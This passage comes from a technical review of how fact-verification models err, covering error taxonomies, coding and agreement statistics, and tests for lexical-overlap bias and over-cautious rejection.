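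In the paper's example of over-cautiousness, the verifier rejected a claim about what the 1,000 genomes project makes possible because the document did not mention the number of genomes. If nothing else in the document identifies the project, the rejection is defensible and the label is doubtful.

Seo and colleagues identified four different types of error in the 68 cases where two readers agreed that a large model, rather than the label, was wrong. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

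| Type | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a fine detail of the claim | 32 (47.1%) | The claim calls the co-founder of a racing team the "youngest son" of his father. GPT-4o checked that he was a son and accepted. |
| Misinterpreting the evidence | 25 (36.8%) | In an article about a photographer in a safari park, "the hunter" is a lion. o3-mini took the phrase to mean the photographer and accepted a false claim. |
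| Over-generalizing | 6 (8.8%) | A transcript records that a council motion "carries". o3-mini accepted the claim that the vote was unanimous. |
| Numerical error | 5 (7.3%) | GPT-4o counted 13 patients in a vaccine group of 14 and rejected a correct difference in infection rates. |

Three of the four examples are false acceptances, but the types don't specify a direction. They also don't correspond one-to-one with the types in the previous table. The claim about the photographer repeats two sentences of the article word for word, so a coder using Rao and Callison-Burch's list could reasonably classify the error as lexical overlap bias.

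The sample of 68 large-model errors favours those with persuasive explanations, because people read only the cases whose reasoning GPT-4o-mini had approved. Nearly half still involve an overlooked detail, although GPT-4o-mini's three tasks included checking that the reasoning covered every part of the claim. A language model that grades rationales evidently misses many of these omissions, so it can't replace a human coder.

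### Types that describe the claim

A third scheme sorts errors by what is wrong with the claim. For *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) took summaries that were fully supported by their source documents and had language models insert one error of a chosen type into each. After filtering, the test set contained 267 summaries with an error and 252 without. Human checkers found a problem in only 2 of 140 sampled items. The table gives an example of each type, based on the document about the clinic in Lund, where twelve of the forty patients on the new drug had a severe attack within a year. The last column shows how many flawed summaries of each type GPT-4o labelled "no error" when its prompt included one worked example.

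| Type | What is wrong | Example | Accepted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | the action or relation | The clinic refused forty asthma patients a new drug. | 3 of 85 |
| Entity | a person or thing | The clinic gave forty asthma patients a new vaccine. | 3 of 21 |
| Circumstance | a time, place, number or other detail | Within a month, twelve patients in the drug group had a severe attack. | 0 of 29 |
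| Co-reference | what a pronoun or similar expression refers to | Forty patients received a placebo, and twelve of them had a severe attack. | 4 of 64 |
| Discourse link | the order or causal relation of events | The clinic started giving out the drug after twelve patients in the drug group had a severe attack. | 18 of 30 |
| Extrinsic | information found nowhere in the document | The clinic gave forty asthma patients a new drug made in Denmark. | 0 of 38 |

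The advantage of this design over sorting errors afterwards is that the number of claims of each type is known in advance, so each type has its own error rate. Summaries with discourse-link errors make up 11% of the flawed summaries but 64% of GPT-4o's false acceptances, because the model accepted 60% of them and only 4% of the rest.

The scheme can't classify false rejections, because a supported claim contains no error to classify. Most of the mistakes made by the verifier that Bai and colleagues trained from the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 were false rejections. It accepted only 2 of the 267 flawed summaries but rejected 30 of the 252 correct ones, while GPT-4o accepted 28 flawed summaries and rejected 20 correct ones. Bai and colleagues read some of their verifier's false rejections and found that it often objected to harmless condensation, such as a summary that mentions one museum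 exhibit to represent a list. The verifier detected nearly all the flawed summaries partly because its training errors came from the same procedure as the test errors. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, inserted the test errors, the verifier's average accuracy over the seven labels fell from 92.3% to 81.5%.

Assigning types consistently also proved hard in the test. GPT-4o found all 28 circumstance errors for which it gave a readable answer, but labeled 12 of them "predicate". DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 38 of the 64 co-reference errors "entity", which is understandable because a pronoun that refers to the wrong person also puts the wrong person in the sentence. Merging the six types into fewer groups reduces the confusion but loses some detail.

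Labeling a claim by type doesn't explain why the verifier got it wrong. A verifier could wrongly accept "Forty patients received a placebo, and twelve of them had a severe attack" because nearly all the words appear in the document, or because it failed to connect the number in one sentence with the group in another. Labels for the claim and for the verifier's mistake are most useful together. Testers can use the first to find which types of claim a verifier gets wrong, and treat the second as a hypothesis about why.

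### One verifier's errors in three domains

Rao and Callison-Burch compared their verifier's errors on LLM-AggreFact, on the scientific claims in SciFact and on a set of 2,634 mathematical claims. Rao and colleagues made the mathematical set by having GPT-4o turn each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, into a document, a claim with the correct answer and a claim with a plausible wrong one.

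The two papers report the same main figures and should count as one study. Rao and Callison-Burch call the model ClaimTrace and Rao and colleagues call it ThinknCheck, but both describe a compressed version of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, trained on the same 24,100 explanations from GPT-4o-mini.

The published percentages do not all have the same denominator. For LLM-AggreFact they are shares of all examples, including those the verifier got right, and for the other two sets they are shares of errors. The two kinds of share are related by

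$$\text{share of all examples} = \text{share of errors} \times \text{error rate}$$

The verifier was right on 52.2% of the mathematical claims, an error rate of 47.8%. For the other sets the papers give only balanced accuracy, 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact and 64.7 on SciFact. Treating those scores as plain accuracy gives rough error rates of 22% and 35%. The last two columns use these rates, and "about" marks a converted figure.

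| Test set | Type | Published figure | Share of all examples | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | lexical overlap bias | 5.3% of examples | 5.3% | about 24% |
| LLM-AggreFact | insufficient aggregation | 4.6% of examples | 4.6% | about 21% |
| SciFact | over-cautiousness | 41.4% of errors | about 15% | 41.4% |
| SciFact | negation or temporal confusion | 32.8% of errors | about 12% | 32.8% |
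| Mathematical set | arithmetic reasoning | 43.2% of errors | about 21% | 43.2% |
| Mathematical set | over-cautiousness | 25.0% of errors | about 12% | 25.0% |
| Mathematical set | insufficient aggregation | 22.7% of errors | about 11% | 22.7% |

Aggregation failures make up 22.7% of errors in mathematics and 4.6% of all examples on LLM-AggreFact. The fivefold difference is misleading because the denominators differ. Aggregation failures are a little more than twice as common in mathematics when both figures are shares of all examples, and about equally common when both are shares of errors. Rao and colleagues make a similar comparison when they describe overlap bias as lower on the mathematical set (3.9%) than on LLM-AggreFact (5.3%), but they don't give the denominator of the 3.9%. If it is a share of errors, like the other mathematical figures, it amounts to about 1.9% of examples, and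 the gap is wider than the published one.

The ranking of errors within each set doesn't depend on the conversion. Overlap bias ranks first on LLM-AggreFact, over-cautiousness on SciFact and arithmetic on the mathematical set. This fits the content of the sets, since most LLM-AggreFact claims need only direct matching and every mathematical claim needs a calculation.

The mathematical profile is the weakest of the three. Half the claims in that set are supported, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, and this verifier's was 52.2%. A coder looking for a reason behind each error can always attribute it to a calculation, even when the verifier was in effect guessing.

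The text of both papers also omits how many errors the researchers coded, who coded them and how often two coders agreed. Sorting every error on LLM-AggreFact's 29,300 test claims would have meant reading roughly 6,400 verdicts by hand, so using a sample would be reasonable, but its size matters. A difference such as 5.3% against 4.6% would be well outside sampling noise with 6,400 coded errors but indistinguishable from it with 200. The lack of any agreement figure is a bigger problem, because one error can easily fit two types. The profiles are good evidence that the mix of errors changes with the domain, but only weak evidence for the exact percentages.

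### A coding procedure

A more reliable procedure keeps facts about an error apart from guesses about its cause, and preserves the denominators. It has six steps.

The first step is to count how many supported and unsupported claims the verifier accepted and rejected in each dataset. All later percentages are based on these four counts.

**2. Setting aside errors not caused by the verifier's judgement.** Wrong labels, missing evidence, unreadable output and later processing can all produce a wrong verdict. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues read 150 errors on their all-supported claims, 30 from each of five models, in a test where a search tool supplied the passages. In 36.0% of cases, the search had not returned the supporting passage. In another 8.7%, the testing program couldn't parse the reply and recorded it as "not determined", which counted as a false rejection. The remaining 55.3% were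 errors of judgement, in which the verifier had the right passage but lowered its verdict to "partially supported" because some detail, such as an exact count, was not there word for word.

Pavlíček and colleagues found an even larger role for later processing. Their system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite label, and the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, which the system's rules overturned.

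*R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking system, provides a template for sorting errors. Its main categories are failed retrieval, insufficient or ambiguous evidence, faulty citations, a wrong choice by the verifier and a badly set confidence threshold. Each has subtypes, including "other".

**3. Sample each direction separately.** Verifier B from the earlier example made 312 false rejections and 10 false acceptances. A random sample of 50 from all its errors would probably contain only one or two false acceptances. A better sample includes all 10 false acceptances and a random 50 of the false rejections, with the results weighted to match the full set. Each sampled false rejection represents 6.24 in the full set, so if 20 of the 50 look over-cautious, the estimate is about 125 of the 312. Without weights, a type found in 5 of the 10 false acceptances would seem to account for 5 of 60 errors, or 8%,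 instead of 5 of 322, or under 2%.

**4. Answer fixed questions instead of choosing one type.** Two coders read the claim and the document and write down:

- the subclaim that decides the correct verdict;
- the sentences that support or contradict that subclaim, and whether there is more than one;
- whether the document states the subclaim outright or only implies it;
- whether the claim and the document differ in a negation, a time or an order of events;
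- whether the verdict requires a calculation.

A program can measure lexical overlap, so the coders don't need to judge it. If the verifier writes a rationale, the coders read it only after answering these questions, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence their answers. They then note any statement in the rationale that the document doesn't support, and whether the rationale's conclusion matches the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a mismatch for the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model's reasoning concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported", which a rule then changed to "not enough information".

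An error can belong to several types. For example, a false rejection in which the evidence is spread over two sentences and only implies the claim could come from aggregation failure or over-cautiousness. Finding out which one is responsible takes an experiment, in which the tester adds a sentence that states the fact outright, or moves the two pieces of evidence together, and runs the verifier again.

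**5. Correct verdicts need coding too.** A feature common among errors may be just as common among correct answers. Suppose 150 of 200 unsupported claims have high lexical overlap with their documents, and a verifier accepts 30 of those and 10 of the other 50. It accepts 20% of each group, so these results show no overlap bias, even though three-quarters of the false acceptances have high overlap. The claims compared must have the same label, since supported claims naturally share more words with their documents.

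**6. Measure agreement, then publish the counts.** Raw agreement is the share of items on which two coders gave the same answer. It can be high by chance when one answer dominates, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder had kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

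Kappa can also be misleadingly low when two people almost always agree. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce social-science results. In that study, two people checked the labels that a program had given to 27 differences between original and reproduced results. One marked all 27 labels correct, and the other marked 26 correct and was unsure about one. Observed agreement is 26/27, or 96%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 26/27, so kappa is 0. The same pair agreed only 48% of the time on the source of the error, largely because one of them chose "unsure" more often. Reporting both raw agreement and kappa for each question makes both problems visible and shows which questions are too vague to use.

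An agreement score is also less reliable when few items were coded twice. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of scientific citations that misrepresent their sources, publishes a count for every category, from 431 citations with no supporting evidence to 18 marked "other", out of 1,453. For one part of the data it reports a kappa of 0.763, conventionally called substantial agreement. But only 15 citations in that part were coded twice, about two for each kind of error, so a few different answers would have changed the kappa a lot. In a second part, 49 citations were coded twice.

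Small categories also need an interval around each percentage. The standard error used for planning a test set breaks down near 0% and 100%. Bai and colleagues' verifier correctly labelled all 64 co-reference errors, for example, which gives a standard error of zero. They use the Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

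where $\hat p$ is the measured share, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 64 out of 64, it runs from 94.3% to 100%. Applied to Seo and colleagues' 68 errors, it puts missing details at between 36% and 59% and numerical errors at between 3% and 16%. These ranges cover only the luck of the draw, and can't correct for the way a study selected its errors.

In a hypothetical example, a verifier wrongly rejects 312 of 800 supported claims, and coders classify 50 of these errors, drawn at random. The evidence is in more than one sentence for 20 of the 50 errors (40%, interval 28% to 54%), compared with 15 of 50 correctly accepted claims. The coders agree on 46 of the 50 errors (kappa 0.83). If a report publishes these numbers in one row, a reader can convert them into a share of errors or a share of all claims, and compare them with the same row for another verifier.

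## Testing for false acceptance caused by shared wording

To find out whether a verifier wrongly accepts claims because they share wording with the evidence, a tester has to change the amount of shared wording, or hold it fixed and change the correct label, and then compare the verdicts. Reading a wrongly accepted claim can't show why the verifier accepted it. Researchers worked out the basic method on entailment models in 2019.

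### How a model learns the shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that had learned entailment from MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. They suspected that the models treated a premise as entailing any hypothesis made up of its own words, a rule they called the lexical overlap heuristic. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it.

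Training on MNLI does little to discourage the rule. The rule gives the right label for 2,158 of the training pairs it applies to and the wrong label for 261, an accuracy of 89%. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label those correctly by adding a second crude rule, that such a negation means contradiction, without dropping the first. That leaves 128 clear counterexamples, about one in every 3,000 training pairs.

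To find out whether models had learned the rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. Half the pairs fit the rule and half break it. The researchers tested four models, including BERT, an early Google language model that scored 84% on MNLI's own test. All four were right on nearly every pair that fit the rule. On the pairs that broke it, most scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT failed on every pair that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

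BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tests, so the researchers mainly blamed the training data. They retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs of the same kinds as those in HANS, equal to about 8% of MNLI, and most HANS scores rose sharply. Other training methods can strengthen the shortcut, as Rao and colleagues found when they trained a one-billion-parameter verifier with a simple reward.

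Fact-checking datasets soon included false claims that share wording with the evidence but have no odd grammar. *FAVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2021) built its claims from search-engine queries with two right answers, depending on how one reads them. For example, a question about when a film was made could mean the year of filming, 2000, or the year of release, 2001. Swapping the answers gives the false claim that the filming took place in 2001. The best model tested was right on 65% of the claims, while people who checked a sample were right on 95%. Shared wording may explain only part of this gap, because the model may also have lacked the right evidence for some claims.

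### A worked example

The usual measure of shared wording is ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's word pairs that also occur in the document:

$$\text{ROUGE-2 precision} = \frac{\text{word pairs of the claim that occur in the document}}{\text{all word pairs of the claim}}$$

Take a document with one sentence:

> The drug reduced relapse in adults but not in adolescents.

The claim "The drug reduced relapse in adolescents" has five word pairs: "the drug", "drug reduced", "reduced relapse", "relapse in" and "in adolescents". All five occur in the document, so the score is 1.0, yet the claim is false. In the document, "in adolescents" follows the words "but not", which the score doesn't account for. The comparison includes three more claims about the same document.

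| Claim | Correct label | Shared word pairs | ROUGE-2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced relapse in adults. | supported | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| The drug reduced relapse in adolescents. | not supported | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Adults relapsed less often on the drug. | supported | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Adolescents relapsed less often on the drug. | not supported | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

A verifier that relied only on shared wording would accept the first two claims and reject the last two, making one false acceptance and one false rejection. The second claim would be a weak test on its own. The document contains a negation and the claim does not, so a model with the crude negation rule would reject it correctly. The same model would also reject the first claim, which is true, so a test needs both claims.

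Other measures of overlap give different scores. Usmanova and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. For the false claim about adolescents, it is 6 out of 9, or 0.67. If the document had 300 distinct words, the similarity would fall to 0.02, even though just as much of the claim would be copied. ROUGE-2 precision would still be 1.0, but longer documents contain more word pairs and so match more claims by chance. In the four datasets that Usmanova and colleagues compared, the average Jaccard similarity between claims and evidence ranged from 0.047 on ClimateCheck to 0.122 on ClimateFEVER, so a high score in one dataset can be ordinary in another.

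Real cases are harder to diagnose than the drug example. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate lexical overlap bias, the most common error type of their verifier on LLM-AggreFact, with a claim that the football manager Roberto Martinez felt his defender Seamus Coleman deserved a free kick before giving away the penalty that let Swansea draw 1–1. The verifier accepted the claim, but the correct label is "not supported". Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the verifier matched surface phrases. Their paper does not print the source article, however, so a reader can't calculate the overlap or tell which part of the claim lacks support. The diagnosis is plausible, but the claim has several subclaims, and the verifier could have made the same error by missing a detail.

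### Sorting claims by overlap

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested how verdicts change as overlap rises. They ran five systems on the development portion of LLM-AggreFact: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, the largest with seven billion parameters. The procedure works for any verifier:

1. Calculate the ROUGE-2 precision of each claim against its document.
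2. Group the datasets by task. Godbole and Jia used five groups: summaries, answers and reasoning steps from language models, Wikipedia sentences, long answers to questions, and text written from structured data.
3. Within each group, sort the claims by score and cut the list at percentiles into five bins.
4. Run the verifier with one fixed threshold, 0.5 in this study.
5. For each bin, report the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects and, separately, the share of supported claims that it accepts.

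If shared wording has no effect, the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects and the share of supported claims that it accepts should both stay roughly level from bin to bin. If the verifier relies on shared wording, the first share falls as overlap rises and the second goes up. Godbole and Jia found both trends. In the bins with the most overlap, the systems rejected only about half of the unsupported claims among the summaries and the long answers. Every system also often rejected supported claims that shared few word pairs with their documents. The paper plots the values for each bin but does not print them, so a more exact figure than "about half" is not available.

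The same paper reports error rates for each dataset, and two sets of news summaries show a similar contrast. Summaries in AggreFact-CNN copy much more from their articles than those in AggreFact-XSum. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, measured how much of a summary consists of copied fragments and got 0.80 for the CNN summaries and 0.55 for the XSum ones.

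| System | False acceptances, CNN | False acceptances, XSum | False rejections, CNN | False rejections, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 93.2% | 44.9% | 1.5% | 25.1% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 59.3% | 36.6% | 10.0% | 26.6% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 69.5% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 71.2% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 27.7% |

All four systems accepted far more of the unsupported summaries in the CNN set, which has more copying, and rejected fewer of the supported ones. But the CNN summaries are also more than twice as long, and their "not supported" labels are unreliable. The printed percentages fit a total of 59 unsupported CNN summaries, of which MiniCheck 7B accepted 41. Seo and colleagues reviewed 47 such labels and overturned or removed at least 26. At the same rate, about 33 of the 59 would be in doubt, and many of the 41 acceptances might be correct.

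Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate, and they list this as a limitation. The assumption matters most in the bins with high overlap, because a summary that copies nearly everything from the article but is labelled "not supported" is either subtly wrong or mislabelled. A tester who uses this design should first reread the claims labelled unsupported in the bin with the highest overlap.

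The top bin may also hold few unsupported claims. If 200 of a task group's 1,000 claims are unsupported, an even spread would put 40 of them in each bin. If the verifier rejected 20 of those 40, the 95% Wilson interval for its rejection rate would run from 35% to 65%, which is too wide to compare two verifiers. Where copied claims are mostly true, the top bin would hold even fewer than 40, so the tester has to add unsupported claims to it.

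An earlier study, *FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022), used the same design to compare two training sets. It split 1,431 news summaries from the FactCC test set into five subsets by how much their wording overlapped with the article's. The overlap score multiplied the share of the summary's words that appear in the article by a measure of how far the summary copies one continuous stretch. The study then trained two copies of the same small model on MNLI plus 100,000 further examples. For one copy, the extra examples came from FactCC's training data, whose false summaries were made by rules such as swapping names. For the other, a language model wrote false summaries by methods that included putting facts from the article in the wrong places.

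The copy trained on rule-made examples dropped to a score of about 50 on the subset with a median overlap of 0.9, no better than always giving the same answer. Most of its errors on that subset were false acceptances. The other copy did better on all five subsets, with its largest lead on this one. Both copies had the same architecture and the same basic training, so the difference comes from the extra examples.

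Zhang and colleagues also suspected that shared wording leads to false acceptance, although they did not group sentences by word overlap. Their method, InFusE, gives each summary sentence an entailment score between 0 and 1, and some unsupported sentences scored close to 1. In a sample the researchers read, most of these sentences shared nearly all their wording with the document and differed in a few words or in word order. The entailment model behind InFusE was trained partly on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with one sentence that supports it and one that does not, which should discourage relying on shared wording. However, the researchers did not report how many of the sampled sentences fit this pattern, or how often supported or low-scoring sentences had the same degree of overlap.

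### Comparing claims that fit the shortcut with claims that break it

The other design uses only claims with high overlap. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, define the HEUR score (short for "heuristic") as a difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{HEUR} = \text{accuracy where the shortcut is right} - \text{accuracy where the shortcut is wrong}$$

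To test a fact verifier, the tester has it judge claims whose words nearly all appear in the document, half of them supported by the document and half not. The tester then takes the verifier's accuracy on the supported claims, where relying on shared wording gives the right answer, and subtracts its accuracy on the unsupported claims, where that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Bandel and colleagues applied the score to the part of HANS that tests word overlap. They trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and measured each model after one pass through the training data and after six.

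| Model | Passes | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |

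The paper prints 4.2 in the last row, but the two accuracies beside it give 7.2. Larger models and longer training both reduced reliance on the shortcut. Ordinary validation scores barely reflected this, ranging only from 83.8 to 89.3 across the eight rows. BERT base's validation score rose by less than a point between one training pass and six, while its HEUR score fell by 75.

A model can have a low HEUR score and still perform poorly. After six passes, BERT base had a HEUR score of 18.5 but an average accuracy of about 53% on the test, barely better than guessing. A verifier that answered at random would score 0, one that rejected everything would score −100, and one that accepted everything would score 100, the same as one that accepted only claims with high overlap. A report should therefore give both accuracies, their difference, and the false acceptance rate on unsupported claims with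 low overlap. If that rate is as high as the rate on unsupported claims with high overlap, the verifier accepts too much in general and shared wording is not the cause.

A model can also pass HANS and fail other tests. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, with pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", no model in the study got more than 42% right on the pairs where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. RoBERTa large nearly solved HANS, but a version of MiniCheck built on it had the same trouble with copied but unsupported claims when Godbole and Jia tested it. HANS uses short sentences about doctors and judges, so a verifier for long documents needs a test made from long documents.

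Such a test needs false claims written in the document's own words. Crossing two true facts, as Park and colleagues did, produces claims that people could plausibly get wrong. Asking a language model to make small changes is easier but less reliable. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, first asked a model to subtly alter a source passage so that it no longer supported the text citing it. Reviewers found that the model often changed something unrelated, so the citation was still valid. Someone therefore has to read every altered claim or passage before it enters the test.

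The false claims should also not give themselves away. In FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia, Park and colleagues found that word pairs such as "is only" and "incapable of" were typical of refuted claims. They measured this with local mutual information, which compares how often a word pair *w* and a label *c* occur together with how often chance would bring them together:

$$\text{LMI}(w, c) = P(w, c)\,\log\frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

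If "only" appears mostly in the unsupported claims of a new test, a verifier can reject them for that word without comparing them with the document, and it will then seem not to rely on shared wording. Listing the word pairs with the highest scores for each label shows which claims to rewrite.

### True claims rejected for lack of shared words

A verifier that depends on shared wording also rejects true claims that use different words. Rao and Callison-Burch say this is why MiniCheck 7B rejected the claim that water boils at 100C when the document gave only 212F. Their own verifier accepted the claim, and they say it handled the conversion correctly.

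The model's rationale contains the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F, followed by the true statement that 100°C equals 212°F. These statements contradict each other, so the correct verdict doesn't show that the model knows the conversion, and the model might have accepted any temperature.

Testing three claims would distinguish the possible explanations. Each claim has three word pairs and shares one of them, "water boils", with the document, so overlap in word pairs can't explain any difference between the verdicts.

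| Claim | Correct label | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 212F. | supported | rejecting any claim with few shared word pairs |
| Water boils at 100C. | supported | failing to convert, if the verifier accepts 212F |
| Water boils at 100F. | not supported | accepting a number without checking the unit |

Larger tests show that the error is common. In the bins with the least overlap, all five systems that Godbole and Jia tested had trouble recognizing supported claims. MiniCheck 7B rejected 6% of the supported summaries in AggreFact-CNN and 28% of those in AggreFact-XSum, whose summaries copy less from the source. Godbole and Jia point out that such rejections penalize a language model for good behaviour, since a useful summary paraphrases and draws valid conclusions. The eight-billion-parameter verifier from Bai and colleagues also tended to reject summaries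 that condensed the document, though they did not measure overlap.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) looks for factual errors in peer reviews by extracting the statements a reviewer makes about a paper and having a verifier check each one against the paper. Its score for telling wrong comments from right ones fell from 63.0 to 54.0 (50 is chance) when MiniCheck 7B replaced its usual verifier, Jev. The cause was false alarms on correct statements. Among statements that did not accuse the paper of leaving something out, MiniCheck 7B gave 25.5% a probability of support below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev. Reviewers usually describe a paper in their own words, so low word overlap with the paper could explain the false alarms. But the study did not sort the statements by overlap, and a reviewer's statement can also be hard to check because its evidence is spread over many pages.

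### Evidence on newer models

The models in the overlap studies above date from 2024 or earlier. Papers on newer models mostly argue that the problem persists, but don't measure it against overlap. *Is this Citation on Point?* warns that an entailment model may mistake a shared topic for support, even when the cited page doesn't support the specific statement. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) makes a similar point about biomedical claims. A model that treats every abstract on the right subject as support will accept too many claims, and one that treats missing evidence as contradiction will reject too many.

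Liu and colleagues come closest to a test. They suspected that models check only the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if that part is supported. Ordinary test sets can't reveal this because the error in their false claims is usually in the prominent part, such as a changed number. They therefore used GPT-5-mini to write false claims whose directly checkable facts are all supported, but which combine those facts incorrectly. People removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, leaving about 200 for each of three datasets. On clinical trial reports, the models rejected the following shares of false claims.

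| Model | Ordinary false claims | False claims with supported facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% | 12.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 76.8% | 14.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.6% | 73.4% | 20.2 |

Every model accepted more of the new claims than of the ordinary false ones. Among the Qwen3 models, the smaller ones improved quickly with size on ordinary false claims but lagged far behind on the new ones. This suggests that verifiers of up to eight billion parameters would do worse than the table shows, although Liu and colleagues tested general models rather than purpose-built verifiers.

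The result is indirect evidence about shared wording. A false claim that keeps every directly stated fact probably keeps much of the document's vocabulary too, but Liu and colleagues did not calculate the overlap. Rejecting these claims also often requires combining several facts, so a model without any overlap bias could still accept them. Calculating ROUGE-2 precision for both sets of false claims and comparing verdicts at equal overlap would show how much of the drop is associated with shared wording.

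### Reasonable cue, or harder claims?

One objection to all these tests is that a good judge should use shared wording as evidence, since most claims that copy their document are true. How reliable that evidence is depends on the proportion of supported claims. Suppose that 60% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones have high word overlap with their document. The table applies these rates to 1,000 claims with the label mix of two LLM-AggreFact datasets.

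| Label mix | Supported, high overlap | Unsupported, high overlap | Accepting high overlap is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN, 90% supported | 540 | 30 | 95% of the time |
| Reveal, 23% supported | 138 | 231 | 37% of the time |

Shared wording is a good cue to truth on the news summaries but does worse than chance on the reasoning steps. The objection therefore has some force for a developer whose claims are nearly all true and who wants the fewest errors overall. But such a developer usually runs a verifier to catch the few false claims, and one that relied on shared wording would miss all 30 false summaries among the 570 with high overlap. Utama and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model trained on FactCC's data did well only on easier test cases, where copied summaries tended to be true and freely worded ones false.

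A more serious problem for the tests is that a claim's overlap with its source can affect how hard the claim is to judge. An unsupported claim with high overlap often differs from a supported one by a single word, while one with low overlap may be about something else entirely. A verifier could therefore accept more unsupported claims with high overlap because they are harder, without using overlap as a cue. It could also reject more supported claims with low overlap, because a free paraphrase is harder to match to its source than a copy. Both trends that Godbole and Jia found could arise this way.

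McCoy and colleagues checked whether the HANS examples where the shared-wording rule fails are simply harder for people. Ninety-five crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% for such workers on MNLI, so HANS was harder overall. But their accuracy was similar where the rule was right (75%) and where it was wrong (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. Difficulty alone would not explain why the models were almost perfect on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. Neither Godbole and Jia nor Utama and colleagues report a comparable human check for each bin, so their results leave the question more open.

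Testers can check whether shared wording causes their own verifier's false acceptances by taking false claims with high overlap and rewording each one without changing its meaning, as "Adolescents relapsed less often on the drug" does in the drug example. Annotators who have not seen the originals confirm that the new versions are still unsupported. The verifier then judges both versions. Since both make the same false statement about the same document, a higher acceptance rate for the copied wording suggests that the wording is the cause. Such differences do occur, as Godbole and Jia cite a 2024 study by Ramprasad and Wallace that found people could game automatic checkers with edits that keep a claim's meaning.

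Suppose the test has 200 pairs and the verifier accepts the copied version of 50 and the reworded version of 30, with 20 pairs in which it accepts both. The pairs with matching verdicts carry no information about the effect of wording. That leaves 30 pairs in which the verifier accepted only the copied version and 10 in which it accepted only the reworded one. McNemar's test compares the two numbers, *b* and *c*:

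$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 3.2$$

If wording made no difference, a value above 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so this verifier accepts some false claims partly because they copy the document. Copying raises the false acceptance rate from 15% to 25%. The verifier still accepts 15% of false claims after rewording, and those errors need a different explanation. Running the same comparison on true claims measures the reverse error, by counting the supported claims that the verifier accepts only when they repeat the document's words.

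## Testing for over-cautious rejection of scientific claims

A scientific abstract often supports a claim without using its terms. The abstract reports a measurement, and the claim states the conclusion a specialist would draw from it. A verifier that requires an explicit statement will reject many such claims, and over-cautiousness was the most common error Rao and Callison-Burch found on SciFact. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes, however, because they depend on how the dataset was labeled.

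### What SciFact contains

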